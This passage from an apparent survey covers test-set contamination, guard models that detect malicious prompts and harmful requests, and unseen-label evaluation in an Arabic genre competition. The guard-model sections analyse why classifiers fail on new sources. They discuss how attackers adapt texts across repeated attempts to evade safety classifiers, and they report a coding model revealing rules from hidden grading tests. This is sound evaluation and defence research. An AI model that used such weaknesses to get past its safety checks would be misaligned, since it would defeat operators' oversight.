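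The evidence for text classification is weaker. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) compares zero-shot language models with Naive Bayes, a simple word-counting method trained on labelled texts. On Amazon reviews, a dataset that has long been public and is also in BTZSC, the language models scored up to 98.0% and Naive Bayes 88.2%. On a sentiment set that Sada and colleagues considered less exposed, Naive Bayes led by 81.7% to 73.0%. This could be because the language models had memorised the Amazon reviews, or because the second task is harder to do without examples.

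Finding a test item in the training data does not show how much it raised the score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect by deliberately training models on the answers to test items. Each of 2,048 new coding tasks had four possible answers, and an arbitrary secret pairing determined which was right, so an unexposed model could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the secret pairings for a different half of the tasks, and compared their results on every task. Across two models and two kinds of code, exposure raised accuracy from about 25% by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. The gain was almost as large on paraphrased tasks, at 3.2 to 10.3 points.

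In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on text containing up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test set. Up to ten copies made little difference to the scores, but at about 100 copies the scores jumped to the ceiling. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, these models did no better than models that had never seen the test set.

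The difference may come from the task. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to write out a whole solution, whereas Singh's only had to choose one of four values, which is closer to choosing a label. Singh's models were also at least 20 times larger. Leakage may therefore still raise scores on reworded copies of public classification sets, including dialect benchmarks such as VALUE and EnDive, which rewrite public English test sets and keep the labels. If memorising the standard sentences helps a model less on the dialect versions, the dialect gap will look too large. If it helps equally on both, the gap may look right, but both scores will be too high.

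### Defences and their limits

Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues kept all their test sets except the sentiment ones off the public web and give researchers access on request. To test closed models such as GPT-5, they still had to send the texts, without the correct labels, to outside companies. Competition participants also receive the test texts, and some teams in the AraGenre 2026 task labelled them automatically.

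Hiding a test from a model while it works does not help if the test was in its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose grading tests are hidden from the coding agents. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included rules found only in the hidden tests on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor. An automatic judge did the counting, and the model could have guessed some of the rules, such as the ranges of the four voices in a task that asks for a harmony in the style of Bach.

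A model cannot have memorised text written after its training ended, so some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, regularly add new questions. But each batch needs new labels, and new events and vocabulary can lower the score even if no older test data had leaked. A batch also stops being fresh for any later model trained on it. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) uses fresh items as a control, but notes that these cannot show whether the models had memorised MNLI, the older inference dataset in the study.

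The same study searched pretraining text for exact sequences of 13 words or word pieces from its test items, a common length for such checks. This method finds only verbatim copies and requires access to the pretraining text, which the researchers had only for an earlier version of one model. It also works poorly on short messages. The voice-assistant commands in BTZSC average eight word pieces, so most are too short to contain a sequence of 13.

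Translation also hides contamination from such checks. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four models on Arabic translations of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and then tested them in English. Accuracy rose for all four, and Mistral's went from 57.7% to 69.0%. A detector that looks for unusually confident word predictions had an AUC of 0.33 to 0.44 on the English questions, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

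Checking only the texts can also miss differences in the labels. Beskorovainyi at first reported that Ru-Jev's toxicity score had risen from 0.722 to 0.954. However, the newer release had trained on all five wordings of the two toxicity labels, while the older one had trained on only one. With that wording, the older release scored 0.961.

**Invented labels.** A made-up label name cannot occur in the training data, but it tells the classifier nothing about the category, as Ru-Jev's near-chance scores on opaque codes showed. If the designer adds a definition, such as "ZOVEK: requests to play music", the test measures whether the model can apply a new name to a familiar concept. Invented content is better suited to detecting leakage. In Singh's experiment, the right value could not be inferred, so any model that reliably scored above 25% must have had access to the secret pairings.

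In *Prompt the Unseen*, Jung, Yu and Shim (2025) trained models to name objects in images. They split the object names by meaning into 1,780 seen and 1,246 unseen names, and kept the unseen names out of all the text they trained on. With four options per question, their main model scored 84.2% on seen objects and 74.2% on unseen ones. But they trained only the small layer that connects an image encoder to a language model. The encoder had already been trained on images with captions, and the language model on ordinary text, so both sets of earlier training data probably included most of the "unseen" words.

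*DialectLLM* similarly uses separate sets of dialect words to generate its training and test dialogues. This separation also covers only the fine-tuning data. To keep a word or dialect from a model completely, researchers would have to filter all the pretraining text and train the model from scratch. Schaeffer and colleagues could control their pretraining text because their largest model had only 344 million parameters.

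## Withholding whole sources and harm categories from safety classifiers

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, labels a user's request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answer, as safe or unsafe. Some look for harmful requests, such as asking for help with a crime, while others look for malicious prompts, which try to make a system break its operator's rules. A guard model usually runs separately from the chatbot, so an operator can change what gets blocked without retraining the chatbot.

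The list of things to block keeps growing, because people find new kinds of misuse and regulators, platforms and companies each write their own rules. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extracted over 400 risk categories from more than 150 official policies in eight fields, including finance, law and education, and tested 19 guard models on texts written to break or follow those policies. Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 83.5 on cybersecurity but only 5.3 on texts based on the EU's AI Act, where it flagged 3.8% of the violations. Newer versions of a model tended to cover more risks but sometimes did worse on common ones. A good score on familiar harms is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will catch new ones.

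### When the source gives away the label

Developers usually get malicious texts from research datasets of attacks, and benign ones from email archives or collections of everyday questions. If one dataset is all malicious and another all benign, a classifier can get a perfect score by telling the two datasets apart, much as the fake news classifiers did by detecting Reuters articles.

For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged a very small dataset with a similar one for most tests, which left 17. Six of these are entirely malicious, five are entirely benign and six are mixed, though two of the mixed ones are more than 90% malicious. Based on the published sizes and label shares, a program that knew only which dataset each text came from would be right about 90% of the time if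 it always chose that dataset's more common label, compared with 53% if it always answered "benign".

The classifiers in the study are linear probes. A general language model, Llama-3.1-8B in the main experiment, processes each text, and the program records the model's internal activations at the end of the user's message as a list of 4,096 numbers. A logistic regression learns to separate malicious from benign texts using those numbers. It trains in minutes, so it is practical to repeat the training once for every dataset.

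### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's main score is AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious text a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Suppose two malicious texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two benign ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The malicious text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1. Calculating AUC doesn't require a threshold for flagging a text.

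In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the program shuffles all the texts into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Every dataset then appears on both sides. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the classifier trains on every dataset except one and is tested on that one:

score for dataset i = metric(classifier trained on all datasets except D_i, tested on D_i)

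Fomin's Llama-based classifier had an AUC of 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 when each dataset was left out in turn. This means it put 0.4% of the malicious-benign pairs in the wrong order in the first test and 8.8% in the second. The gap in AUC was 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. All four models had an AUC above 0.99 with cross-validation, so a developer could not have predicted from those scores that the Qwen probes would do so much worse on a new source.

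The AUC of 0.912 is computed on the pooled scores of 17 classifiers, each trained with a different dataset left out. Pooling is necessary because a dataset with only malicious texts has no AUC of its own. But the classifiers' scores may be on different scales. The best threshold for flagging a text ranged from 0.01 on some left-out datasets to 0.73 on another, so part of the drop in AUC could come from differences in scale rather than from worse ranking of texts within each dataset.

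Six of the datasets have an official test set, so readers can compare accuracy on new texts from a source included in training with accuracy on the same source when it is left out. The two columns of scores use different samples of each dataset.

| Dataset | Malicious texts | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to obtain a password) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
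| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (company emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

When trained without the Enron emails, the classifier flagged 17.4% of them as malicious. The training data still contained malicious emails from another dataset, LLMail, so the classifier may have learned to treat the email format itself as a sign of malice. Consistent with this, when trained with Enron but without LLMail, it missed 28.6% of the malicious emails.

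Accuracy also fell on mixed datasets, with a weighted gap of 12.5 points between the two kinds of test across five of them, so single-label datasets don't fully explain the drop. The datasets may also disagree about what counts as malicious. Accuracy on SafeGuard barely fell, perhaps because other datasets in the collection resemble it. Fomin warns that a leave-one-dataset-out test is too easy when the datasets were built in similar ways, and that it can overestimate or underestimate accuracy when they differ from real traffic.

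Results for a single dataset did not carry over from one language model to another. The probe on Llama detected 98.9% of InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious instructions in the output of software tools, when that dataset was left out of training, but the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none of it.

### Source and harm in the same features

To test how easily a classifier could identify a text's source, Fomin trained a logistic regression to predict the dataset instead of the label. It was right 89.1% of the time using Llama's raw activations and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, here 131,072. Only a few are active for any text, and each ideally represents one concept.

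These features also make it possible to look for shortcuts one at a time. Let w_j be the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on everything, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

If removing a dataset lowers a feature's weight from 2.0 to 0.1, the feature's retention is at most 0.05, and its usefulness depended on that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5. A cut-off of 0.3 gives 7 features, and a cut-off of 0.7 gives 28. Six of the 14 were clearly more active on malicious texts than on benign ones, so a developer who checked only for that difference would have kept them.

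Removing all 14 features hardly changed the classifier's performance on left-out datasets. Average AUC over the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently contained the same information. Fomin does not claim that these 14 cause the gap.

Seven standard remedies did not close the gap either. The table shows how each changed accuracy on left-out datasets. Fomin tested the last remedy on Gemma and the others on Llama.

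| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier so that a second one cannot name the dataset | +0.4, unstable between runs |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each text by the inverse of its dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight each text by the inverse square root of its dataset's size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
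| Balance malicious and benign texts | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Set 22 dataset-dependent features to zero | +0.7 |

The most informative of these experiments removed the 16 directions that identify a dataset. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the dataset directions also help to detect malicious texts. The effect of removing the dataset directions varied between datasets, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent.

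The remedies try to discard features that identify a source and keep features that indicate harm. When every text in a dataset is malicious, a classifier can't tell these apart from that dataset alone, because every habit of its writers predicts the label. Benign texts in the same format and on the same subjects would provide the comparison needed to separate them.

### Leaving out a whole category

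A dataset left out of training may closely resemble one that stays in. Fomin also ran a leave-one-category-out test, which removes all the datasets of one category. AUC was 2.8 points lower and accuracy 2.6 points lower than in the leave-one-dataset-out test. Nearly all of the drop in detection was in one category.

| Category left out | Accuracy, one dataset left out at a time | Accuracy, whole category left out |
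|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (2 datasets) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training (2 datasets) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Malicious instructions in documents or tool output (3 datasets) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign texts (5 datasets) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The two datasets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, produce very similar activations in the model. When AdvBench was left out of training, the classifier could still learn much of what it needed from HarmBench. When both were left out, it missed more than half of the harmful requests.

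The small drops in the next two rows do not prove that the classifier can handle an unfamiliar category. Several mixed datasets that contain jailbreaks stayed in training when the jailbreak datasets were removed, so that category was never fully withheld. The datasets within a category can also differ so much that training on one helps little with another. Accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when the other two datasets in its category were removed as well. When single datasets were left out, results also varied widely within categories, such as 90.8% on AdvBench and 42.8% on HarmBench.

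*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters for Russian and English. One of its test sets covers 17 topics, each with harmful texts and benign ones on the same subject, such as fascism and the history of fascism. The test texts were kept out of training, but 13 of the 14 harm categories that the paper reports for the training data also appear among the test topics. The macro F1 of 0.937 on this set therefore mostly measures performance on new examples of harm categories seen in training.

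Extremism, copyright infringement and military conflict have no training category. The table compares them with the other topics, using the results for user requests.

| Topic | Training category | F1 on unsafe requests | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 topics | yes | 0.942 | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| Weapons, one of the 13 | yes | 0.882 | 24.5% | 1.8% |
| Extremism | no | 0.940 | 12.7% | 0.0% |
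| Copyright infringement | no | 0.885 | 14.5% | 9.1% |
| Military conflict | no | 0.875 | 14.5% | 10.9% |

On the three topics without a training category, false alarms were twice as common as on the other 13, while misses were only slightly more common. Each single-topic percentage is based on 110 requests, so a rate of 14.5% is uncertain by about 7 points either way. Three topics are also too few to establish a general pattern, and results were not good on weapons, which did have a training category.

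The three topics were probably not entirely new to the model. About 80% of the unsafe training texts have no category label, and some of those may concern extremism or war. The fixed instruction before every text also lists "extremist ops", "military disinfo" and abuse of intellectual property under other headings. To withhold a category properly, the designers would have had to search the unlabelled texts for it and delete it from the instruction.

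This model's performance fell more on a new source than on a new topic. Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 Russian conversations before development and tested the finished model on them once. The model flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies, or 56%, compared with 4.3% of safe replies in a set used during development. The reserved replies are in an unusual style and the sample is small, but even the lower end of the 95% interval is 45%. Like the disinformation detectors that flagged truthful posts rewritten in dialect, this model erred mainly by flagging harmless text.

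### Classifiers that read a written policy

An operator can write the rule for a new harm into a guard model's input instead of retraining the model. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes an 8-billion-parameter model with 28 built-in risk categories. With each request, an operator can add a category, or widen or narrow an existing one.

The training data for this ability included new rules that another language model wrote for already labeled texts. Some rules kept the original label and others reversed it. For example, a harmless text might be paired with a rule that bans its subject, which makes the correct label "unsafe". Because similar content can be safe under one policy and unsafe under another, the model cannot rely on the content or its source alone.

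The team built two tests. In one, a simulated online shop introduces new rules, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property. In the other, the rules widen or narrow existing categories. Recall is the share of violations that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are violations.

| Model | New shop rules: recall | Precision | F1 | Changed categories: recall | Precision | F1 |
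|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct answer | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, with written reasoning | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B, with written reasoning | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

All five models did worse when a category changed than when a new one appeared. If half the texts in the second test are violations, a model that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67, the same as GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's. About a third of the texts that YuFeng-XGuard flagged in this test were allowed. One likely reason is that the input contains only the names of the built-in categories. The model learned their definitions in training, so an instruction to narrow a category has to override that training. A new shop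 rule, by contrast, comes with its full description.

It is unclear how unfamiliar the shop rules were, since some of the machine-written training rules may resemble them. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B are general language models not specially trained as guards, but with written reasoning they did about as well as YuFeng-XGuard or better. They need more computing time per text, which matters for a program that checks every message.

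A test of whether a classifier follows its policy has to include texts whose label changes with the policy. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for text and images from Ant Group, uses 2,000 examples in four equal groups: safe texts that stay safe under the new policy, unsafe texts that stay unsafe, safe texts that become unsafe because a new rule covers them, and unsafe texts that become safe because no active rule covers them. Each example also includes rules that do not apply. A classifier that ignored the policy and gave every text its usual label would score 50% on these groups. In the team's evaluation with changing rules, SingGuard's average accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model for text and images.

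The word "unseen" can also refer to the form of the input. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, call an input "policy-unseen" if the verdict depends on a policy supplied from outside and the model's training had no such inputs. They started from Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small guard model for requests and answers, and rewrote 1,000 safety cases in up to five forms, including conversations and AI agent logs. Training pulled the model's internal representations of the same case in different forms closer together.

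UniGuard's F1 rose from 4.3 to 64.8 on PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether an agent's actions broke a stated policy, and from 56.7 to 74.9 on DynaBench, which uses policies written by users. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a much larger general model that has since been superseded, scored 81.8 on PolicyGuardBench and 76.9 on DynaBench. PolicyGuard-4B, a model trained to detect policy violations, scored 87.6 and 72.0. If half the cases in PolicyGuardBench are violations, flagging all of them would give an F1 of 66.7, slightly above UniGuard's 64.8, so UniGuard's score may be less impressive than the size of the improvement suggests.

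The model's confidence also became more reliable. Its expected calibration error, the average difference between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, fell from 41.4 to 10.0 points on PolicyGuardBench. Operators who send uncertain cases to human reviewers need this difference to be small. The tests mainly show that the model can apply what it knows about harm to input in an unfamiliar form. Pham and colleagues do not claim that it can handle entirely new policies or kinds of harm.

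### People who adapt to the classifier

In all these tests, the designers fixed the texts before the classifier judged them. Someone who wants to get past a classifier can try a text, see whether it is blocked, and change it. A low average error rate on held-out texts is little protection against that. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of malicious texts. If each attempt were an independent draw, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through would be

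1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Real attempts to get past a safety classifier are not independent. People learn from each refusal, which raises the chance that a later attempt succeeds, and an operator can suspend an account after several blocked messages, which lowers it. Leave-one-dataset-out and leave-one-category-out scores don't measure either effect.

Fomin notes that a classifier that scores almost the same on left-out datasets as in cross-validation may still be easy to evade, and cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Oblakov and colleagues tested altered spellings and keyboard layouts, but chose every alteration in advance and did not test attacks designed against the released model. Kang and colleagues included texts optimised against guard models, and most of the 19 models remained vulnerable, although they resisted better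 on the most severe harms.

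## Separating the causes of a drop: the AraGenre 2026 task

If a safety classifier does badly on a dataset left out of its training, the cause may be a new kind of harm, a new format, a new group of writers, or a harder dataset. A single score can't separate these causes. AraGenre 2026, a competition in sorting Arabic texts by genre, is a useful case because its organisers changed nearly everything between the practice data and the final test, and published scores for both. Genre here means what a text is for and how it is written, as with a news report or a song, not its topic.

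### The texts and the labels

*AraGenre 2026* (El-Haj, Ezzini and colleagues, 2026) describes labels on two levels. Every text has one of six broad genres (Informative, Creative, Interactive, Learning, Legal or Religious) and a specific genre within it, such as advice columns within Interactive.

| Set | Texts | Broad genres | Specific genres | Origin of the texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 140 | 5 | 7 | mostly synthetic |
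| Development | 110 | 6 | 6 | mostly synthetic |
| Final test | 27,972 | 6 | 74 | natural |

The released data had examples of all six broad genres but no labelled examples of the 74 specific genres in the final test. For the specific genres, participants received only names and English definitions, which ChatGPT drafted and the organisers corrected. For example, "Administrative and secretarial jobs" covers job advertisements that mention office duties, scheduling and documentation.

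The final texts came from existing collections of financial news, job advertisements, constitutions, school materials, song lyrics and other writing. The texts are in Modern Standard Arabic, Classical Arabic and several dialects. Many of these collections are public, so the language models that some teams used may have been pretrained on the texts.

Participants had ten weeks, from 18 May to 26 July 2026, to work with the development data, and five days for the final test. Of the 46 registered teams, 17 completed the test.

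### How the scoring works

The scoring program calculates macro F1 separately for the broad and the specific genres and averages the two:

F_hier = (F_broad + F_specific) / 2

The scoring does not check that the two labels are consistent, so a system could label a text both Legal and "Sudanese song lyrics". A missing answer counts as wrong.

The broad and specific halves of the score weight the texts differently. Of the 74 specific genres, 42 are Informative, 12 Learning, 7 Creative, 6 Religious, 4 Interactive and 3 Legal. Informative texts therefore determine 57% (42/74) of the specific score and Legal texts 4%, but each group determines a sixth of the broad score.

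### Scores before and after

The organisers' baseline used a multilingual embedding model to compare each text with the genre definitions, and chose the closest.

| System | Broad macro F1 | Specific macro F1 | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, development data | 0.4658 | 0.4658 | 0.4658 |
| Baseline, final test | 0.3585 | 0.1358 | 0.2472 |
| Average of the 17 teams, final test | 0.6509 | 0.3238 | 0.4874 |
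| HP (second place), final test | 0.9000 | 0.5339 | 0.7169 |
| Thaka (first place), final test | 0.8979 | 0.5725 | 0.7352 |

The two development scores are identical because the development data had exactly one specific genre in each broad genre, so both labels involved the same choice among six options. In the final test, the baseline's specific score fell by 33 points and its broad score by about 11, although there were still six broad genres to choose from. Broad recognition also got harder, but the cause isn't clear from the drop alone. If the baseline picked a specific genre first and then reported the broad genre it belongs to, the 74 candidates affected the broad score too.

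On average, the teams scored 33 points lower on specific labels than on broad ones. Choosing among 74 labels is harder than choosing among six, and a system that recognises a text as informative still has to choose among the 42 labels in that family.

El-Haj and colleagues could match 13 of the teams to their entries on the development data. These teams averaged 0.9344 there and 0.5261 in the final test, a fall of 41 points. The four unmatched teams averaged only 0.36 in the final test, so the 13 were stronger than the field as a whole.

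Part of this fall comes from inflated development scores rather than from the final texts. Each team's development score is its best one, and participants had the development labels, so they could tune their systems to that data for weeks. With only 110 texts, the score of a system that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of about three points, so picking the best of several entries favours lucky ones. The baseline, which started much lower, lost 22 points. El-Haj and colleagues warn that the two phases are not samples from the same distribution, and they don't attribute the fall to any one cause.

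### What the leading teams did

Thaka's system asked a language model to choose among the specific genres of one broad family, using their definitions. Two further models then labelled the text again, choosing from all 74 genres, and the system used their agreement to decide whether to correct the first answer. Finally, the system moved texts from genres it had chosen too often to neighbouring genres it had chosen too rarely.

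That last step helps because macro F1 weights every genre equally, and a genre that a system never predicts has an F1 of zero. Raising five such genres from 0 to 0.5 would add 1.7 points to the official score, close to Thaka's winning margin of 1.8. The step relies on a guess about how common each genre is, which is reasonable for a balanced benchmark but risky for a stream of real texts.

The runner-up, HP, had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite label the test texts from the definitions and a few examples. It then fine-tuned two Arabic encoders, MARBERTv2 and ARBERTv2, on the roughly 28,000 texts with these labels. The encoders therefore trained on the test texts themselves, including examples of every "unseen" genre, before classifying them. The training labels came from Gemini rather than from people, so the correct answers did not leak. But the score of 0.7169 measures how well the method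 sorts a fixed collection of texts that it can train on first. A publisher sorting an archive can do this, but a message router can't train on a new kind of request before the first one arrives. HP could have measured how well the method handles texts it hasn't trained on by fine-tuning on Gemini's labels for half the texts and scoring the other half.

The third-placed team, NAMAA, first used fine-tuned encoders, which generalised poorly. It then switched to the language model DeepSeek, gave it the official definitions and no labelled examples, and took a vote over three answers per text. Claude helped settle the remaining disagreements. This system scored 0.7013.

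Another team, Phoenix, which came sixth with 0.5800, also used the test texts as a group. For each genre g it computed the mean m_g and standard deviation d_g of that genre's scores over the whole test set, and rescaled every score s:

z = (s − m_g) / d_g

This correction removes the advantage of a vague definition that is moderately close to almost every text. Like the constants in calibrated stacking, it can change which label is chosen, but it needs no labelled texts.

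At the other end of the ranking, the Northwestern team matched texts to definitions using an embedding model without further training, and scored 0.3302. The ranking suggests that strong language models helped a lot, but the teams differed in many ways, and the organisers' summary does not include scores with single components removed.

### What changed at once

Between the development data and the final test, these things changed:

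- The specific genres were new.
- The number of candidates rose from 6 to 74.
- Natural texts replaced synthetic ones, which brought in new sources, subjects and lengths.
- Dialects and Classical Arabic played a larger part. The examples that the organisers print for the development genres are all in standard Arabic.
- The register and spelling varied more, from formal to informal and with or without vowel marks.

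*What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) proposes treating any dataset as a sample from a space with many dimensions, including dialect, topic, genre and the writer's age or gender. Two datasets that differ in one of these usually differ in others.

The published AraGenre results don't include scores by dialect. Such scores would be hard to interpret anyway, because some labels name a dialect. The label "Sudanese song lyrics" specifies both a purpose and a dialect, so no song in standard Arabic could have it. If a system misclassifies these texts, it may have failed to identify them as songs or as Sudanese.

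The source data would allow a better analysis. *Tarab* (El-Haj, 2026) presents one of the collections, 2.56 million verses from songs and poems, with separate fields for dialect, for country or historical era, and for whether the verse comes from a song or a poem. The organisers could use these fields to score lyrics by dialect. They could also rescore the existing answers with all the dialect-specific lyrics labels merged into one. A system that did well on the merged label but badly on the separate ones would be recognising songs but confusing dialects. Some errors on individual verses would be unavoidable, since most verses have only three to eight words.

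Job advertisements have a different problem. *ArabJobs* (El-Haj, 2025) contains 8,546 of them from four countries, and one of its 20 categories is "Admin and Secretarial". The AraGenre label for office jobs is probably based on this category. The categories came from recruitment websites that each used their own list, and GPT-4 helped merge them. A label like this describes the subject of a text more than its purpose, and a one-sentence definition may not convey how the websites and GPT-4 separated office work from, say, customer service.

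The label here does not name a dialect, so comparing advertisements for the same kind of job across countries could test the effect of regional wording. However, length would confound the comparison, because the Saudi advertisements average 117 words and those from the United Arab Emirates average 29.

### Test cells that would separate the causes

Measuring the effect of each change requires varying it while holding the others fixed. AraGenre has results for only two combinations of conditions, and they differ in every condition. The following tests would fill in some of the missing combinations.

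| Extra test | Score to compare it with | Cause it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Natural texts from the six development genres, with six candidates | The same system's development score | Natural instead of synthetic text |
| The same natural texts, with 68 of the new genres added as candidates | The score on those texts with six candidates | Number of candidates |
| Final texts, after training on other labelled texts from all 74 genres | The same system's final score without that training | Lack of labelled examples |
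| Texts from one genre in both standard Arabic and a dialect, ideally translations of each other | The standard Arabic score | Dialect |

Some of this requires only computing time. The organisers already have the final texts with their correct labels, so they could offer each system the right genre and five wrong ones instead of all 74. The task would be harder if the five wrong genres came from the same broad family as the right one instead of being chosen at random, and the difference in scores would show how much of the error comes from confusing related genres.

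The test with additional training needs the most labelled data, and designers leave it out more often than the other tests. *WILDS (2020)*, a benchmark of shifts between real collections of images, texts and other data, explains why it matters. Researchers usually measure a shift by comparing a model's score on familiar data with its score on new data, but the new data may be harder for any model, including one trained on it. In photographs of wheat fields, for example, the wheat is denser in some regions, which makes the heads harder to count. *WILDS* therefore recommends keeping the test set fixed and changing the training data. Few collections have enough labelled examples from the new source to train on those alone, so *WILDS* often mixes some into the usual training set while keeping the set's total size about the same.

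Even a system trained on examples of all 74 AraGenre genres would make errors, because some genres overlap and, as El-Haj and colleagues acknowledge, a text can have more than one purpose. If such a system scored 0.70 on the specific genres, for example, Thaka's 0.5725 would be about 13 points below what is achievable with these labels, and about 43 points below a perfect score.

Filling in the cells does not always give a separate number for each cause, because the causes can reinforce each other. In the table below, two cells use the rounded averages of the 13 AraGenre teams, and the other two are invented.

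| Texts | Six development genres | 74 new genres |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.93 (measured) | 0.75 (invented) |
| Natural | 0.80 (invented) | 0.53 (measured) |

Switching to natural text costs 13 points with the familiar genres and 22 points with the new ones. The change of genres costs 18 points on synthetic text and 27 on natural text. A designer who changes the text first would attribute 13 points to it, and one who changes the genres first would attribute 22. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, resolve this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. It averages a cause's effect over every order in which the changes could occur:

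effect of text = (0.13 + 0.22) / 2 = 0.175

effect of genres = (0.18 + 0.27) / 2 = 0.225

The two add up to the whole drop of 0.40. Averaging divides the drop fairly between the causes, but it hides that the combination is worse than the separate effects suggest, so the four cells are worth publishing as well. The number of cells doubles with each additional cause, from four for two causes to 32 for the five changes listed above.

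Zhang and colleagues avoid collecting data for every cell by reweighting existing examples. Each example's weight is its probability in the new data divided by its probability in the old. If informal texts are three times as common in the new data, each informal text in the old data counts three times. The method can't handle an unseen label, because the old data has no examples of it to reweight. It also requires the designer to know which variables influence which others.

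In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) divide a drop differently, into the shares due to familiar but harder examples, a changed relationship between the input and the right answer, and examples that were rare or absent in training. For AraGenre, the last share would probably be almost the whole drop, since the 140 synthetic texts resemble very little of the final set. The division could be more informative for a German intent classifier tested on dialects close to the standard.

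A few text experiments isolate one cause by design. *BERT Goes Off-Topic (2023)* holds the genres fixed and changes only the topic. For entertainment, for example, it builds a training set of 100 argumentative texts, 100 instructions, 100 news reports and so on, choosing the texts least related to entertainment. It compares a classifier trained on this set with one trained on texts of the same genres that are about entertainment. However, genre is still correlated with source in its collection, because the news comes from news agencies and the personal writing from a set of blogs.

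The strictest design crosses the factors, so that every value of one occurs with every value of the other. In one collection used to test author identification, the same people write on the same topics in several genres. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift (2023)* reports that withholding a genre hurt performance more than withholding a topic on this collection. A 2018 competition in the same field changed the topic and the type of writing together, so its scores could not show which mattered more.

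Designers of intent tests can do something similar with existing data. *Universal Domain Adaptation for Robust Handling of Distributional Shifts in NLP (2023)* uses old and new data that share some labels but not others. Results on the shared labels show the effect of the change in texts, and the unshared labels add the effect of new categories. For news headlines, the old data are from 2012 and the new data are from each of five later periods, so the results also show whether the loss grows with time.

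### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Extra test cells show which change in the texts caused a drop, but not whether including a few such texts in the training data could have prevented it. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposes a test for this. It requires a model that has finished its ordinary training and a challenge set split into a small training part and a test part.

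1. Measure the model on the original test set and on the challenge test set.
2. Continue training on a small number of challenge examples, and stop when the score on ordinary validation data no longer improves.
3. Measure the model on both test sets again.

If the model now does well on both the original test set and the challenge set, its original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model seems unable to learn what the challenge set requires. If the score on the original test set falls, the two sets conflict in some way, for instance because their mixes of labels differ.

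The share of the gap that closes is

(C_after − C_before) / (O_before − C_before)

where C is the score on the challenge set and O the score on the original one. A model that starts at 0.80 on ordinary texts and 0.50 on the challenge set, and then reaches 0.77 on the latter, has closed 90% of the gap.

Liu and colleagues applied the test to six challenge sets. Five are for natural language inference, and the sixth, Adversarial SQuAD, is for question answering, with a misleading sentence added to the passages.

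| Challenge set | Change to the ordinary examples | Effect on the gap | Effect on the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the second sentence | 100 examples close over 90% | Score stays high |
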